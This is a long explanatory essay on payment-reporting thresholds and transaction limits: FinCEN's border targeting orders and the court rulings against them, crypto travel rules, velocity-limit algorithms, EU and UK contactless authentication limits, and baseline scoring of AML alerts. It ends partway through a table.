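The launderers in TD Bank's Colombian scheme withdrew about $200 at a time, far below the CTR threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold until splitting transactions is no longer worthwhile. FinCEN tried this in 2025 for cash transactions near the Mexican border. The European Union has removed the minimum for a different duty, so crypto firms must send customers' details with transfers of any size.

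### The $200 order

Since 1988 the Treasury has had the power to make businesses in a chosen area report smaller transactions for up to 180 days at a time. Congress created these geographic targeting orders because launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from the federal trial court for the Western District of Texas, describes several earlier targeting orders. One in 1991 made a single Houston money transmitter report amounts over $100. Another in 1996 covered cash remittances of $750 or more from the New York area to Colombia and the Dominican Republic. Both followed criminal investigations of particular businesses.

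FinCEN's much broader order of March 2025 required every money services business in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to file a CTR on cash transactions above $200. These businesses change currency, cash cheques, sell money orders and send money abroad, often for people without bank accounts. FinCEN chose $200 to cover nearly all the transactions that drug cartels might split, while leaving out trivial amounts. Banks in those ZIP codes kept the $10,000 threshold.

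A lower threshold makes splitting harder. Moving $1 million without a report takes about 100 transactions just below $10,000, but about 5,000 just below $200. Each transaction incurs a fee, takes time, and gives a clerk another chance to notice something odd.

A lower threshold also multiplies the reports on everyone else. Five Texas businesses that sued over the order had been filing about 60 CTRs a month between them and expected to file nearly 20,000 a month under it. FinCEN estimates that a business without automated filing needs about 24 minutes per report, which comes to about 8,000 hours a month. The government said the businesses had exaggerated their costs and had not explored automated filing. But even at eight minutes per report, FinCEN's average for all filers, the businesses would need about 2,700 hours a month.

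In *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN*, Judge Koh (2026) describes a small San Diego shop that had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. The order covered at least 99% of its business. The owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, usually had one person on duty and estimated that the reports would take 14 to 17 hours a day. If she negligently failed to file one on a $250 transfer, she risked a $1,430 penalty. In the week the order applied to her, she lost 50% to 60% of the in-store customers she explained it to. Some feared ending up on a list of criminals, and others said they would go to a business in another ZIP code, which they could find five minutes' drive away.

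A launderer could make the same drive. The Treasury had foreseen this in 1989, when it said it would keep targeting orders confidential because criminals who learned of them would move to another branch. FinCEN published the border order anyway, and some of the ZIP codes it covered were surrounded by uncovered ones. A launderer who wanted to avoid a CTR under the ordinary rule had to split the money, but under the border order he could also drive to an uncovered ZIP code, which is much less work than making 5,000 transfers.

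### Why the courts blocked it

In May 2025, courts in both states issued preliminary injunctions, which block enforcement while a case continues. The Texas injunction protected only the businesses that had sued, while the California injunction covered every affected business in San Diego and Imperial counties. In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the California injunction 2–1.

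Koh, writing for the majority, relied mainly on procedure. The 1988 law lets FinCEN act by "order", which in US administrative law means a decision about particular parties. This order applied to all money services businesses in an area with more than a million people, so it was probably a rule, for which FinCEN should have published a proposal and invited comments. FinCEN had also probably acted arbitrarily by not considering the cost of compliance. The government's only evidence that FinCEN had considered that cost was a heavily redacted memo dated "March XX", with unfinished edits and no approval from FinCEN's director. The government's lawyers could not explain the date. According to McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the shop had not given enough evidence of irreparable harm.

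FinCEN could meet these objections by consulting the public and counting the costs. The Texas court also found that the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and that objection would be harder to meet. When the Supreme Court upheld the $10,000 reporting rule in 1974, it stressed that the rule covered only "abnormally large transactions". A $200 threshold covers most of what these businesses do. If higher courts accept this argument, the Constitution limits how low reporting thresholds can go, though nobody yet knows where that limit is. The Ninth Circuit left the question open. The government also appealed in the Texas case, and the appeals court heard arguments in November 2025 (Tan, 2025, *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*).

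The Western District of Texas also doubted that the reports would be useful. Government lawyers conceded that they had no real information on whether FinCEN could act on the reports, or whether any had revealed how cartels split money. The order had been in force for only four weeks, so the lack of results proves little. The doubt about FinCEN's capacity matters more, because five businesses alone expected to send 20,000 reports a month.

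The Texas judge mockingly asked why FinCEN had not chosen $199, or $198. The same question applies to any threshold above zero. Concern about splitting always favours a lower threshold, so the only reason to stop lowering it is the cost of the extra reports. FinCEN had no clear record of having considered that cost.

### The $1,000 orders

FinCEN let the first order expire in September 2025 and replaced it with one with a $1,000 threshold. FinCEN said the higher threshold would reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses", according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. It has renewed the order twice since, changing the area it covers each time.

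| In force | Cash transactions to report | Area |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2025 | Above $200, below $10,000 | 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | The same ZIP codes, more of Texas and two Arizona counties |
| March to September 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | As before, plus two more Arizona counties and three in New Mexico |
| September 2026 to March 2027 | $1,000 to $10,000 | ZIP codes in five Texas and three New Mexico counties |

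Mondaq (2026) suggests that the expansion of March 2026 reflected changing movements of cash or new concerns among investigators. The latest order, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), dated 2 September, drops California and Arizona without giving a reason. Unlike Texas and New Mexico, both states are in the Ninth Circuit, which had ruled against the first order seven weeks earlier. That ruling is the most likely reason for the change. The $1,000 threshold now applies in El Paso but not in San Diego, regardless of cartel activity in either city.

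All the later orders exempt businesses that an injunction protects from the first one. Raising the threshold lowered the cost, but the later orders are still open to challenge because they too apply to a whole class of businesses and FinCEN again issued them without public comment.

FinCEN also "encourages" businesses to file voluntary SARs on transactions meant to evade the new $1,000 threshold. The filing is voluntary because a money services business does not have to file a SAR on less than $2,000. A customer might send her parents $1,800 as two $900 transfers because she does not want to show her passport. Her transfers now look like structuring because the order created a report for her to avoid.

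They may also be a crime, since section 5324 covers evading targeting orders as well as the ordinary CTR. Prosecutors charged two employees of the Houston transmitter with structuring to evade its $100 threshold, among other offences. A jury convicted them, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had refused their proposed definition of "willfully". A lower threshold exposes people to prosecution over smaller sums, including people with less to hide.

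### How the travel rule works

The travel rule requires details of the sender and recipient to accompany a transfer. When a bank wires money, it puts those details in the payment message. For a crypto transfer, the blockchain, a shared ledger that is usually public, records the amount and the wallet addresses but no names, so the firms at each end have to exchange the names separately.

Suppose Nadia has an account with one crypto firm in the EU and sends €400 in crypto to Paul, who has an account with another.

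1. Nadia enters Paul's name and wallet address and says which firm he uses. Her own firm verified her identity when she opened her account.
2. Her firm confirms that the address belongs to Paul's firm, usually through a messaging network that both have joined. Otherwise it might send her personal details to a stranger.
3. It sends Paul's firm Nadia's name, account number and wallet address, with further identifying details such as her home address and identity document number. The message also gives Paul's name, account number and wallet address.
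4. Paul's firm compares his name with its own records. Both firms check the names against sanctions lists.
5. Nadia's firm transfers the crypto. EU law requires the details to arrive beforehand or at the same time.
6. Paul's firm matches the transfer to the message and credits his account. If details are missing, it must decide whether to accept the transfer, suspend it while it asks for them, or send the crypto back.

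Both firms keep the details for five years, and investigators can ask for them. Neither firm reports the transfer to the government unless something about it is suspicious.

### Where the duty begins

FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, extended its travel rule from banks to crypto firms in 2019. Countries may set a threshold of up to 1,000 dollars or euros, below which firms don't have to send the full details. Smaller transfers must still carry the names of both parties and their account numbers or wallet addresses, but firms need not verify this information unless they suspect a crime. A customer who splits a transfer therefore avoids some checks but doesn't become anonymous.

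In June 2025 FATF revised this standard, Recommendation 16, and kept the 1,000 threshold. Cross-border payments between individuals above that threshold will have to include the sender's name, address and date of birth in a standard form. Payment firms will also need tools against fraud and error, such as a check that the recipient's name matches the account. Countries have until the end of 2030 to make the changes.

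The EU requires full details to accompany every transfer between crypto firms, even one of €5, although FATF allows countries to require less for small transfers. The rule is in the Transfer of Funds Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1113, which has applied since December 2024. A strict rule makes sense for crypto because software can split a payment into hundreds of transfers in minutes, often for a small fee, while splitting cash takes many visits to a counter.

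In the United States the duty begins at $3,000, and smaller transfers need not carry any details. In 2020 FinCEN proposed lowering this to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, and with the Federal Reserve it proposed the same threshold for a related record-keeping rule. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that both proposals ended on 9 November 2026. The agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters feared extra work for small institutions and trouble for people sending money home, who might turn to services with less oversight. Others wanted a higher threshold because inflation has reduced the value of $3,000 since 1995.

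FinCEN had argued that criminals were moving money in smaller amounts. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for crypto users, replied that the change would subject more ordinary transactions to "warrantless financial surveillance", according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026). The agencies withdrew the plan without settling either point. Their reasons were that more than five years had passed, the industry and the law had changed, and they wanted more comments before making any new proposal.

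The $250 threshold would have been an awkward compromise, because it would have imposed most of the cost of a zero threshold without removing the incentive to split transfers. A customer who now divides a large sum into transfers just below $3,000 would have needed about 12 times as many to stay below $250, which is tedious by hand but easy for a program.

### Firms that cannot exchange details

Different thresholds cause problems when transfers cross borders. Suppose a customer of an American firm sends $2,000 in crypto to Paul. Paul's EU firm must check for her details, even though the American firm doesn't have to attach them. Paul's firm can ask for the details, and the American firm may supply them, but Paul has to wait in the meantime. If a sending firm repeatedly fails to supply details, EU law requires the receiving firm to take steps that can end in refusing its transfers. A firm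 in a country with no travel rule may have no system for sending customer details.

Two willing firms can have the same problem if they use messaging networks that do not connect. A high threshold limits the delays to large transfers, but with no threshold every payment between the two firms is delayed, which gives honest customers a reason to choose routes that don't involve a firm.

### Wallets outside the system

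One such route is a self-hosted wallet, which the owner controls directly with a secret key. If Nadia sends crypto from her self-hosted wallet to Paul's, no firm takes part and the EU regulation does not apply. If she withdraws crypto from her firm to a self-hosted wallet, her firm has to collect details of the sender and recipient, but no firm at the other end receives or checks them.

Above €1,000, Nadia's firm must also assess whether she owns or controls the wallet. She can prove this by signing a message with the wallet's key or by sending back a small agreed sum. The €1,000 threshold gives customers a reason to split withdrawals, which the EU removed for transfers between firms. Two withdrawals of €900 avoid the ownership check if the firm looks at each one separately. The check also can't establish who ends up with the crypto, because Nadia can pass it to someone else a minute later.

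It reduces privacy in a way that an ordinary bank transfer does not. Once the firm knows that an address is Nadia's, it can read the address's whole history on a public blockchain, including payments that did not involve the firm. An investigator with a good reason to follow her money can use this link, but so can a thief who steals the firm's records.

American regulators also proposed rules for self-hosted wallets in 2020. The proposal, described in National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026), would have required banks and money services businesses to keep records of transactions with these wallets above $3,000 and report those above $10,000 to FinCEN. They would also have had to report multiple transactions that together exceeded $10,000 within 24 hours. FinCEN withdrew the proposal in October 2026.

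### Details on every transfer or a report on every transfer

The EU's zero threshold applies to details that one firm sends another. In 2023, FinCEN proposed a zero threshold for reports on mixing, which means obscuring the source, destination or amount of a crypto transfer. Financial institutions would have had to report transactions of any size that involved mixing and had a foreign link, along with wallet and internet addresses. The definition of mixing included splitting transactions and using a wallet only once. FinCEN withdrew the plan on the same day that it dropped its wallet proposal.

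According to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026), the crypto exchange Coinbase objected that without a dollar threshold, institutions would report large numbers of transactions that nobody considered suspicious. FinCEN still believes that criminals use mixers, but it accepted that the rule's broad definition could discourage legitimate activity and create a large reporting burden.

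A report puts the customer's details in a government database before anyone has a reason to look at them. Under the travel rule, the two firms keep the details until an investigator asks for them, so the government does not automatically receive a record of everyone's payments. The rule is still intrusive, and it leaves copies of people's home addresses and document numbers with firms they did not choose.

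The two duties also require different amounts of work. Escobar's reports would have taken so long because she had to question people at the counter, many of whom did not want to answer, and then fill in a form for each. A crypto firm has already verified its customers, and its software can attach the same details to a €5 transfer as to a €5,000 one. A zero threshold is therefore practical where firms already hold the information and can exchange it automatically, but it could ruin a small shop that deals in cash, as a $200 threshold nearly did.

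Without a threshold, a firm also does not have to link transactions to decide whether the duty applies. Nadia gains nothing by splitting €2,000 into 40 transfers of €50 to Paul, because her name goes with each one. The same approach could suit AI agents, since attaching the principal's name to every action takes no human effort.

The best argument for reporting is that only a central database brings the payments together. If an organiser uses 40 mules at 40 firms, the travel rule attaches a mule's name to every transfer, but not the organiser's, and no firm sees the total. An investigator who already suspects one mule can slowly follow the names from firm to firm. Finding the group without a suspect requires a search across firms, and a database of CTRs would help only if someone had the capacity to search it. Project Hertha's payment system searched across firms using coded account identifiers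 instead of names, so such a search doesn't require a report on every customer.

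## Velocity limits on cards, accounts and wallets

A velocity limit caps the number or total value of transactions within a set period. The travel rule attaches Nadia's name to each of her 40 transfers of €50, but only a velocity limit can stop her from making 400. The payment company checks the limit before the money leaves, so it is useful against stolen cards and hijacked accounts, where a report would come too late.

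### From request to decision

Suppose Omar's payment app lets him send up to $500 a day. He has already sent $420 today and now asks to send $60 to a market trader. The payment company's system handles the request in five steps.

1. It chooses a key, which determines whose payments to add together. The key can be Omar's card, his account, his phone or the recipient.
2. It reads the counter for that key, which shows $420.
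3. It adds any payments that it has approved but not yet completed, and then the new $60.
4. It compares the sum with the limit.
5. It approves the payment, asks Omar to authenticate himself, delays the payment or declines it.

In symbols, the payment is within the limit if

S + P + x ≤ L

where S is the total of completed payments in the window, P is the total still pending, x is the new request and L is the limit. Omar has nothing pending, so the sum is $480 and the payment goes through.

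A poor choice of key can make a strict limit useless. A thief who loads 20 stolen cards onto one phone may stay within the limit on each card, but a counter for the phone adds all his payments together. If the same company handles the payments, a counter for the recipient can catch several accounts paying into one, as Maya and the other mules did. A company can check several keys for each payment, but it needs higher limits for keys that honest people share, such as a family's tablet or a supermarket that thousands of customers pay.

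When a payment exceeds the limit, the bank can ask for authentication, which takes an honest customer a few seconds and stops a thief who has the card but not the PIN. It doesn't help if a fraudster has persuaded Omar to send the money himself, because Omar will pass the test. A delay gives Omar time to ring his bank, but a shopper can't wait an hour at the till. Declining the payment limits the loss whether a thief or Omar is making it, but causes an honest customer the most trouble.

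### Requests that arrive together

Suppose Omar's app sends two requests at almost the same moment, one for $60 and one for $70. If the system reads the counter for both requests before updating it, it finds $420 each time. It calculates totals of $480 and $490 and approves both payments, which brings the amount Omar has actually sent to $550.

The excess grows with the number of simultaneous requests. Omar has $80 of his allowance left, so ten requests of $80 that all arrive before the counter updates could take out $800. A person tapping a screen rarely sends requests this close together, but a program or an AI agent can send hundreds in a second.

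The company can prevent this by reserving the amount of each payment as it approves it. The check and the reservation must happen in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Approving the $60 payment then raises P to $60. When the system checks the $70 payment, it gets $420 + $60 + $70 = $550 and refuses the payment. Once a payment completes, its amount moves from P to S. If a payment fails, the company releases the reservation.

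Sometimes nobody knows the final amount in advance. A hotel may reserve $200 when a guest arrives and charge $150 when he leaves, which frees $50 of his allowance. If the bill comes to $230, the extra $30 needs a new check. Reserved amounts also need an expiry time, since some purchases never go ahead. A late charge can push the total over the limit if the reserved amount has already expired, but too long an expiry time stops the customer from using money he hasn't spent.

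EU law applies a similar idea to authentication. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the code that authorises a card payment to be specific to the exact amount the customer agreed to have blocked. When a customer approves a batch of online payments, the code must be specific to the batch's total and its recipients. Adding a recipient or raising the total makes the code invalid.

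### Three ways to keep the count

The simplest method is a fixed window, in which the counter returns to zero at set times, such as midnight. With a limit of $500 a day, Omar can send $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at 00:01, which is $1,000 in two minutes. A fixed window with limit L can allow up to 2L around a reset.

A rolling window has no reset. For each request, the system adds up the payments made during the preceding period of length W, such as 24 hours, and approves the new payment only if it keeps the total within the limit L. The payments in any period of length W therefore total at most L, because the system counted all the earlier ones when it approved the last.

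For a rolling window, the company has to store the time and amount of each recent payment, whereas a fixed window needs only one running total. The company can save space by storing hourly totals instead and counting the oldest hour in full until all of it has left the window. This method sometimes refuses a payment that an exact count would allow, but it never lets the total exceed the limit.

A token bucket works like an allowance that refills continuously. The bucket holds at most B dollars and refills at a rate of r dollars a day. Each payment takes its amount out of the bucket, and the system refuses any payment larger than what is left. At each request it first updates the balance:

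new balance = the smaller of B and (old balance + r × time since the last update)

The bucket holds at most B at the start of any period of length t, and at most rt flows in during that period. Payments over the period therefore cannot exceed B + rt.

| Method | Most in two minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed daily window, L = $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $15,500 |
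| Rolling 24-hour window, L = $500 | $500 | $500 | $15,000 |
| Token bucket, B = $500, r = $500 a day | About $501 | $1,000 | $15,500 |
| Token bucket, B = $200, r = $300 a day | About $200 | $500 | $9,200 |

The fixed window allows $15,000 in 30 calendar days. The table gives $15,500 because a 30-day period that starts just before midnight includes part of a 31st calendar day.

The smaller token bucket has the same 24-hour maximum as the rolling window, but its monthly total is almost 40% lower. However, Omar can never make a single payment above $200, even if he has spent nothing for a week. A rolling window would let him buy a $400 bicycle. The token bucket suits someone who makes many small payments, and the rolling window is better for someone who occasionally makes a large one.

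None of these methods caps the total over time. At $500 a day, $15,000 can leave one account in 30 days, and $60,000 can leave four. With n accounts and a daily limit of L, up to n × L × d can leave in d days. A company can add a limit over a longer period, such as $3,000 in any 30 days, and require each payment to satisfy both. Omar can then still spend $500 a day for six days, but a thief who controls his account for 30 days can take only $3,000 instead of $15,000. A thief with four accounts can still take $12,000 unless the company also has a key that links them.

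### European limits on payments without a PIN

The EU rules on small card payments use a counter that doesn't reset with time. Banks must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a card) or is (such as a fingerprint). Under Articles 11 and 16 of the Delegated Regulation, banks and other payment providers may skip this authentication for small payments.

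A contactless payment in a shop may not exceed €50. The previous contactless payments since the last authentication must also either total no more than €150 or number no more than five in a row. For low-value online payments, the limits are €30 for a single payment and either €100 or five payments in total.

The word "or" makes a large difference. According to EBA's *Q&A 2018_4225*, an answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA) to a bank's question, a provider can choose to count either money or payments, provided it does so consistently. The two counters produce quite different results for someone using a card without its PIN:

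| Contactless purchases | Counting money, up to €150 | Counting payments, up to five |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coffees at €2 | 75 coffees, €150 | 5 coffees, €10 |
| Groceries at €30 | 5 purchases, €150 | 5 purchases, €150 |
| Petrol at €50 | 3 purchases, €150 | 5 purchases, €250 |

Counting payments and counting money allow the same total spending before a PIN request when the average purchase is €150 ÷ 5 = €30. Counting payments triggers the request sooner if purchases are smaller than that, and later if they are larger. Online, the equivalent average is €20. A thief would presumably make purchases near the maximum, so counting money protects better against theft. It also means that a regular coffee drinker has to enter a PIN much less often.

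The choice hardly matters for average purchases. The ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026) reports 32.9 billion contactless card payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025, worth €0.9 trillion. That is about €27 each, so five average payments total roughly €137.

Providers may also decide payment by payment whether to use the exemption. If they do, they must check both counters and ask for authentication as soon as either reaches its limit, according to EBA's *Q&A 2018_4182*. A thief can then make at most five payments with a stolen card and spend at most about €150.

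The figure is approximate because Article 11 of the Delegated Regulation limits the total of "previous" payments, which, read literally, excludes the pending one. Under that reading, a customer who has already spent exactly €150 could make one more payment of €50, for a total of €200. The EBA's answers refer to the sum of all payments made without authentication. A bank that includes the pending payment when it checks the total against the limit, as Omar's payment company does, complies under both readings.

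#### What resets the counter

These counters do not reset daily. Only strong authentication resets them, so a thief who has used up the €150 on a stolen card cannot take more under this exemption, however long he waits. A daily limit would let him take more each day until someone blocked the card.

To reset the counter, the customer must authenticate with the same card or device. EBA's *Q&A 2018_4038* deals with payment stickers and some smartwatches that can't check a PIN or fingerprint. The questioner wanted customers to reset the counter in a banking app. The EBA said the app can authenticate the customer only as part of a payment with that device, because the limits are there to stop people from using a lost or stolen device indefinitely. If a customer could reset a sticker's counter by confirming something else in the app, they might let a thief make more payments before noticing the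 sticker was missing.

The disadvantage is that each device has its own allowance. A plastic card and its digital version on a phone have separate counters even if both draw on one account, according to EBA's *Q&A 2018_4036*. Someone who steals a handbag containing a card and a payment wristband could spend €150 on each. Phones add less risk because they often require a fingerprint or PIN for each payment.

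The questioner in that case had argued that a single counter for the account would be less safe, because a payment authenticated on any device would reset it for all of them. This is a good reason to reset each device's counter separately, but it doesn't rule out an additional limit on the whole account. The practical objection is stronger, because the industry had no widespread system that could count payments across several devices and currencies, including those accepted offline, and introducing one would have meant replacing most cards and terminals.

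Under EBA's *Q&A 2018_4429*, the limits on online payments belong to the account holder, and anyone the holder authorises, such as a relative, shares them. But the provider counts each payment instrument separately, so issuing a second card adds a second allowance.

#### Attempts that fail

A declined payment moves no money, so a provider doesn't have to count it towards the online limits, but may do so. The questioner in EBA's *Q&A 2019_4785* worried that if declined payments counted, a fraudster's failed attempts would use up the genuine customer's allowance.

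The Delegated Regulation limits failed authentication attempts separately, to stop someone from guessing indefinitely. After at most five consecutive failures within a given period, the provider must block further attempts temporarily or permanently. It must alert the customer before making the block permanent. The limit applies to the number of attempts instead of the amount of money because each wrong guess carries the same risk whether the payment is for €5 or €500.

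#### Exemptions outside the counters

A customer can spend more than the €150 limit without authentication because separate exemptions cover parking and transport fares at unattended machines, payments to recipients on a list that the customer has approved, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient. Online, a provider can also skip authentication for payments that it judges to be low-risk, provided that it keeps its fraud rate below a reference level and checks, among other things, whether the payment fits the customer's usual spending.

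The EU is replacing the law behind these exemptions with a new Payment Services Regulation. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the indicative date for the European Parliament's vote. Governments adopted their position on the text in late October. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which probably means between November 2028 and January 2029. The present limits can stay in use until then.

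### The United Kingdom drops the fixed amounts

The UK kept the EU's structure after Brexit but raised the amounts. From October 2021, a contactless payment could be up to £100, with a PIN required after £300 or five payments. In *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms, asked whether to raise or remove these limits. It noted that prices had risen since 2021, that banks had become better at spotting fraud, and that the United States, Canada and Singapore leave contactless limits to the industry.

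Since 19 March 2026, Article 11 of the UK rules has contained no amounts. Under the FCA's *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* (2026), a provider may skip authentication for a contactless payment that it identifies "as posing a low level of risk", but it must still monitor payments for fraud.

Customers may not have noticed the change. Lewis Silkin's *Banks to have greater flexibility when setting future contactless limits* (2025) reports that the FCA expected most firms to keep their existing limits for the time being, and Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* found that banks were in no hurry to change them when the rule took effect. Banks must refund customers for unauthorised payments if a card is lost or stolen, so a bank that sets its limits too high pays for much of the resulting fraud.

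Banks had not asked for a higher limit on single payments. UK Finance, their trade association, told the FCA that nearly all contactless payments were well below £100 and that a higher cap might encourage card theft. But its members broadly supported removing the "background limits", meaning the cumulative ones. With only a £100 cap on each payment, a thief could take £1,000 in ten payments. The new rule relies on the bank's own monitoring to stop the thief before then.

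This lets a bank treat customers differently. It can ask for a PIN on the second payment if both come from an unfamiliar town, and let a commuter buy her sixth coffee without one. But a customer can no longer work out from the rule when she will need her PIN, and a supervisor can't check compliance by redoing the arithmetic. Under the FCA's guidance, described in Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments* (2026), a significant rise in fraud may be a sign that a firm is using the exemption for payments that do not qualify.

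The guidance also says firms should consider letting customers set their own limits. Someone who never makes a contactless payment above £20 can lower her limit without affecting anyone else. This works best for customers who know about the setting and remember to use it before they lose the card.

### What the fraud figures show

Fraud with lost or stolen contactless cards in the UK came to £41.5 million in 2023, 19% more than in 2022, according to UK Finance figures that the FCA cites. This was about 6% of the £708.7 million lost to all unauthorised payment fraud. FinTech Global's *FCA consults on flexible limits for contactless payments* (2025) gives a contactless fraud rate of about 1.3p per £100 spent, compared with 6p for all unauthorised card fraud.

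Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. EBA and ECB's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts this at around 0.002% of the value of all transactions. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion and cards for €1.3 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports that in the euro area, the value of transfer fraud in the second half of 2025 rose by around 15% in a year, while card fraud fell slightly.

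Limits on small contactless payments can affect only part of card losses. In Belgium, the average fraudulent card payment in 2025 was €129, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026). Even if almost every fraudulent payment had been €50 or less, they could have made up at most 39% of the value (50 ÷ 129). At least 61% of the value therefore came from payments above €50, the limit for the contactless exemption.

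Authentication often fails to stop transfer fraud as well. In Cyprus, fraudsters deceived the account holder into making the payment in 70% of fraudulent credit transfers, and customers have historically borne around 95% of the losses on such transfers. A counter that resets when the customer authenticates doesn't prevent this fraud, because the victim enters the code himself. A daily limit still caps how much he can lose in a day, though it can also obstruct legitimate large payments, such as a deposit on a house. The average fraudulent transfer in Belgium was €2,392, so even a limit of €1,000 a day would have left many victims with substantial losses, and a fraudster could ask for the rest the next day.

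### Honest payments that a limit stops

The EBA and ECB data cover total and fraudulent payments, so they don't show the rate of wrongly declined payments, which is also needed to judge a limit. A bank that refuses a payment usually doesn't learn whether it was legitimate unless the customer complains or proves their identity.

When fraud is rare, even a check with a low false-positive rate can stop many more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose 130 of every million contactless payments are fraudulent, which matches the British rate of 1.3p per £100 if fraudulent and honest payments are the same size. A hypothetical check that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly stops 0.1% of honest payments would catch 104 fraudulent payments and stop about 1,000 honest ones, or about ten for each fraud caught. If the check asks for a PIN, nearly all the honest customers enter it and complete their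 purchase, but if it refuses the payment, they have to leave without their shopping.

The low fraud rate on contactless cards doesn't show how well the cumulative limits worked, because banks also monitored payments for unusual patterns and customers reported lost cards. Contactless purchases are also mostly small, which would keep losses down under any rule. UK Finance says that contactless payments grew much faster than contactless fraud, so the 19% rise in contactless fraud in 2023 doesn't show that the £100 cap was too high.

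The British rule change could provide better evidence once banks begin to raise their limits. But banks with good fraud controls will probably raise them first, so comparing banks would make high limits look safer than they are. A bank could get clearer evidence by randomly assigning customers different limits for a few months and recording the fraud losses under each limit and the legitimate payments it interrupted.

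## Limits based on each customer's expected activity

The UK's contactless rule lets a bank ask one customer for a PIN sooner than another. To do this well, the bank needs a baseline of the activity it expects from each customer. Banks already use baselines to decide which accounts to investigate for money laundering. In that work, they review an unusual payment confidentially instead of refusing it, so an honest customer flagged by mistake may never notice.

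### Building a baseline

A bank starts with what the customer tells it. The customer due diligence rule requires a bank to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship and develop a risk profile (quoted in FinCEN's 2026 proposal to reform anti-money-laundering programmes). When a bakery opens an account, the bank can ask what it sells, how much cash it expects to deposit and whom it will pay.

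The owner may guess wrong about the account's future activity, and a launderer can lie about it. After a few months, the bank has a record of what the customer does. In its guidance *Procedures for the Reporting of Suspicious Transactions* (2021), the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to look for activity that doesn't fit either the customer's past behaviour or the activity expected when the account was opened.

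A customer's history can also mislead. FFIEC gives the example of a cheque-cashing business, which should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers, so large cash deposits would be strange. If it has made such deposits since it opened, they will look normal compared with its past activity. The bank can notice the problem only by comparing the business with a peer group, such as other cheque cashers of a similar size.

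A bad profile also makes later alerts hard to judge. FinCEN found that Gibraltar Private Bank's customer information was so incomplete and inaccurate that analysts could not tell when a change in activity mattered (quoted by the accounting firm CLA, 2018).

### Measuring a departure from normal

A simple way to compare a transaction with a baseline is the deviation score

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

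where x is the new amount and the standard deviation measures how far the customer's amounts typically lie from their average.

Suppose a bakery deposits an average of $8,000 in cash a day, with a standard deviation of $600. A consultant averages $300, with a standard deviation of $200. The bank could apply the same $5,000 limit to both, or raise an alert whenever a customer's score exceeds 3.

| Cash deposited in a day | Score | Uniform $5,000 limit | Score above 3 |
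|---|---:|---|---|
| Bakery, $8,000 | 0 | Alert | No alert |
| Bakery, $10,400 | 4 | Alert | Alert |
| Consultant, $300 | 0 | No alert | No alert |
| Consultant, $2,000 | 8.5 | No alert | Alert |

The uniform limit flags the bakery every day and misses the consultant's $2,000 deposit, which is nearly seven times his usual amount. The score flags only the consultant's deposit, but someone still has to check whether the money came from a legitimate source, such as the sale of a motorbike.

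Even a high threshold produces many alerts at a large bank. If deposits followed a bell curve, an honest customer would exceed a score of 3 on about one day in 740. With 100,000 customers depositing cash each day, that is 135 alerts a day. Real takings are less regular. For example, a bakery's best week may come just before Christmas. Customers with very steady deposits can also get a high score from a small change. If someone's deposits average $300 with a standard deviation of $5, a deposit of $320 scores 4. The bank therefore also needs a minimum amount below which it ignores the score.

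Scoring each day separately leaves the same gap as any limit on single transactions. If the consultant deposits $850 a day for 20 days, each day scores 2.75, but the total is $17,000 rather than the usual $6,000. The bank can score the 20-day total instead. If the daily amounts are independent, its standard deviation is √20 × $200, or about $894, and $17,000 scores about 12.

### From alert to report

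FFIEC's manual for bank examiners divides the work into five stages. For the consultant's $2,000 they would run as follows.

1. The software raises an alert. Alerts can also come from a teller who notices something odd or from a police inquiry.
2. An analyst examines the account, the customer's profile and outside sources such as news reports. She records her conclusions and may recommend whether to file a SAR.
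3. A manager or committee makes the decision. The bank should record the reason even if it decides not to file.
4. If it files, it writes a narrative of what happened and why it looks suspicious. It does not have to establish what crime, if any, lies behind the money.
5. It watches for further activity. The manual describes a follow-up SAR within 120 days of the last one, but refers examiners to the October 2025 answers for current guidance.

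The 30-day filing period begins only when a review finds that the activity meets the definition of suspicious. An alert alone does not start it, because an inheritance or a house sale can trigger an alert. Under the manual, this review should take a "reasonable period of time", with no set number of days.

FFIEC calls the decision to file a SAR "an inherently subjective judgment". Examiners should therefore focus on how the bank makes its decisions, and shouldn't criticise it for failing to file one SAR if it followed a sound process, unless the failure was significant or in bad faith.

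### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose one customer in 1,000 launders money, and the software flags 90% of launderers and 5% of honest customers. A bank with 100,000 customers gets these results:

| | Customers | Alerts |
|---|---:|---:|
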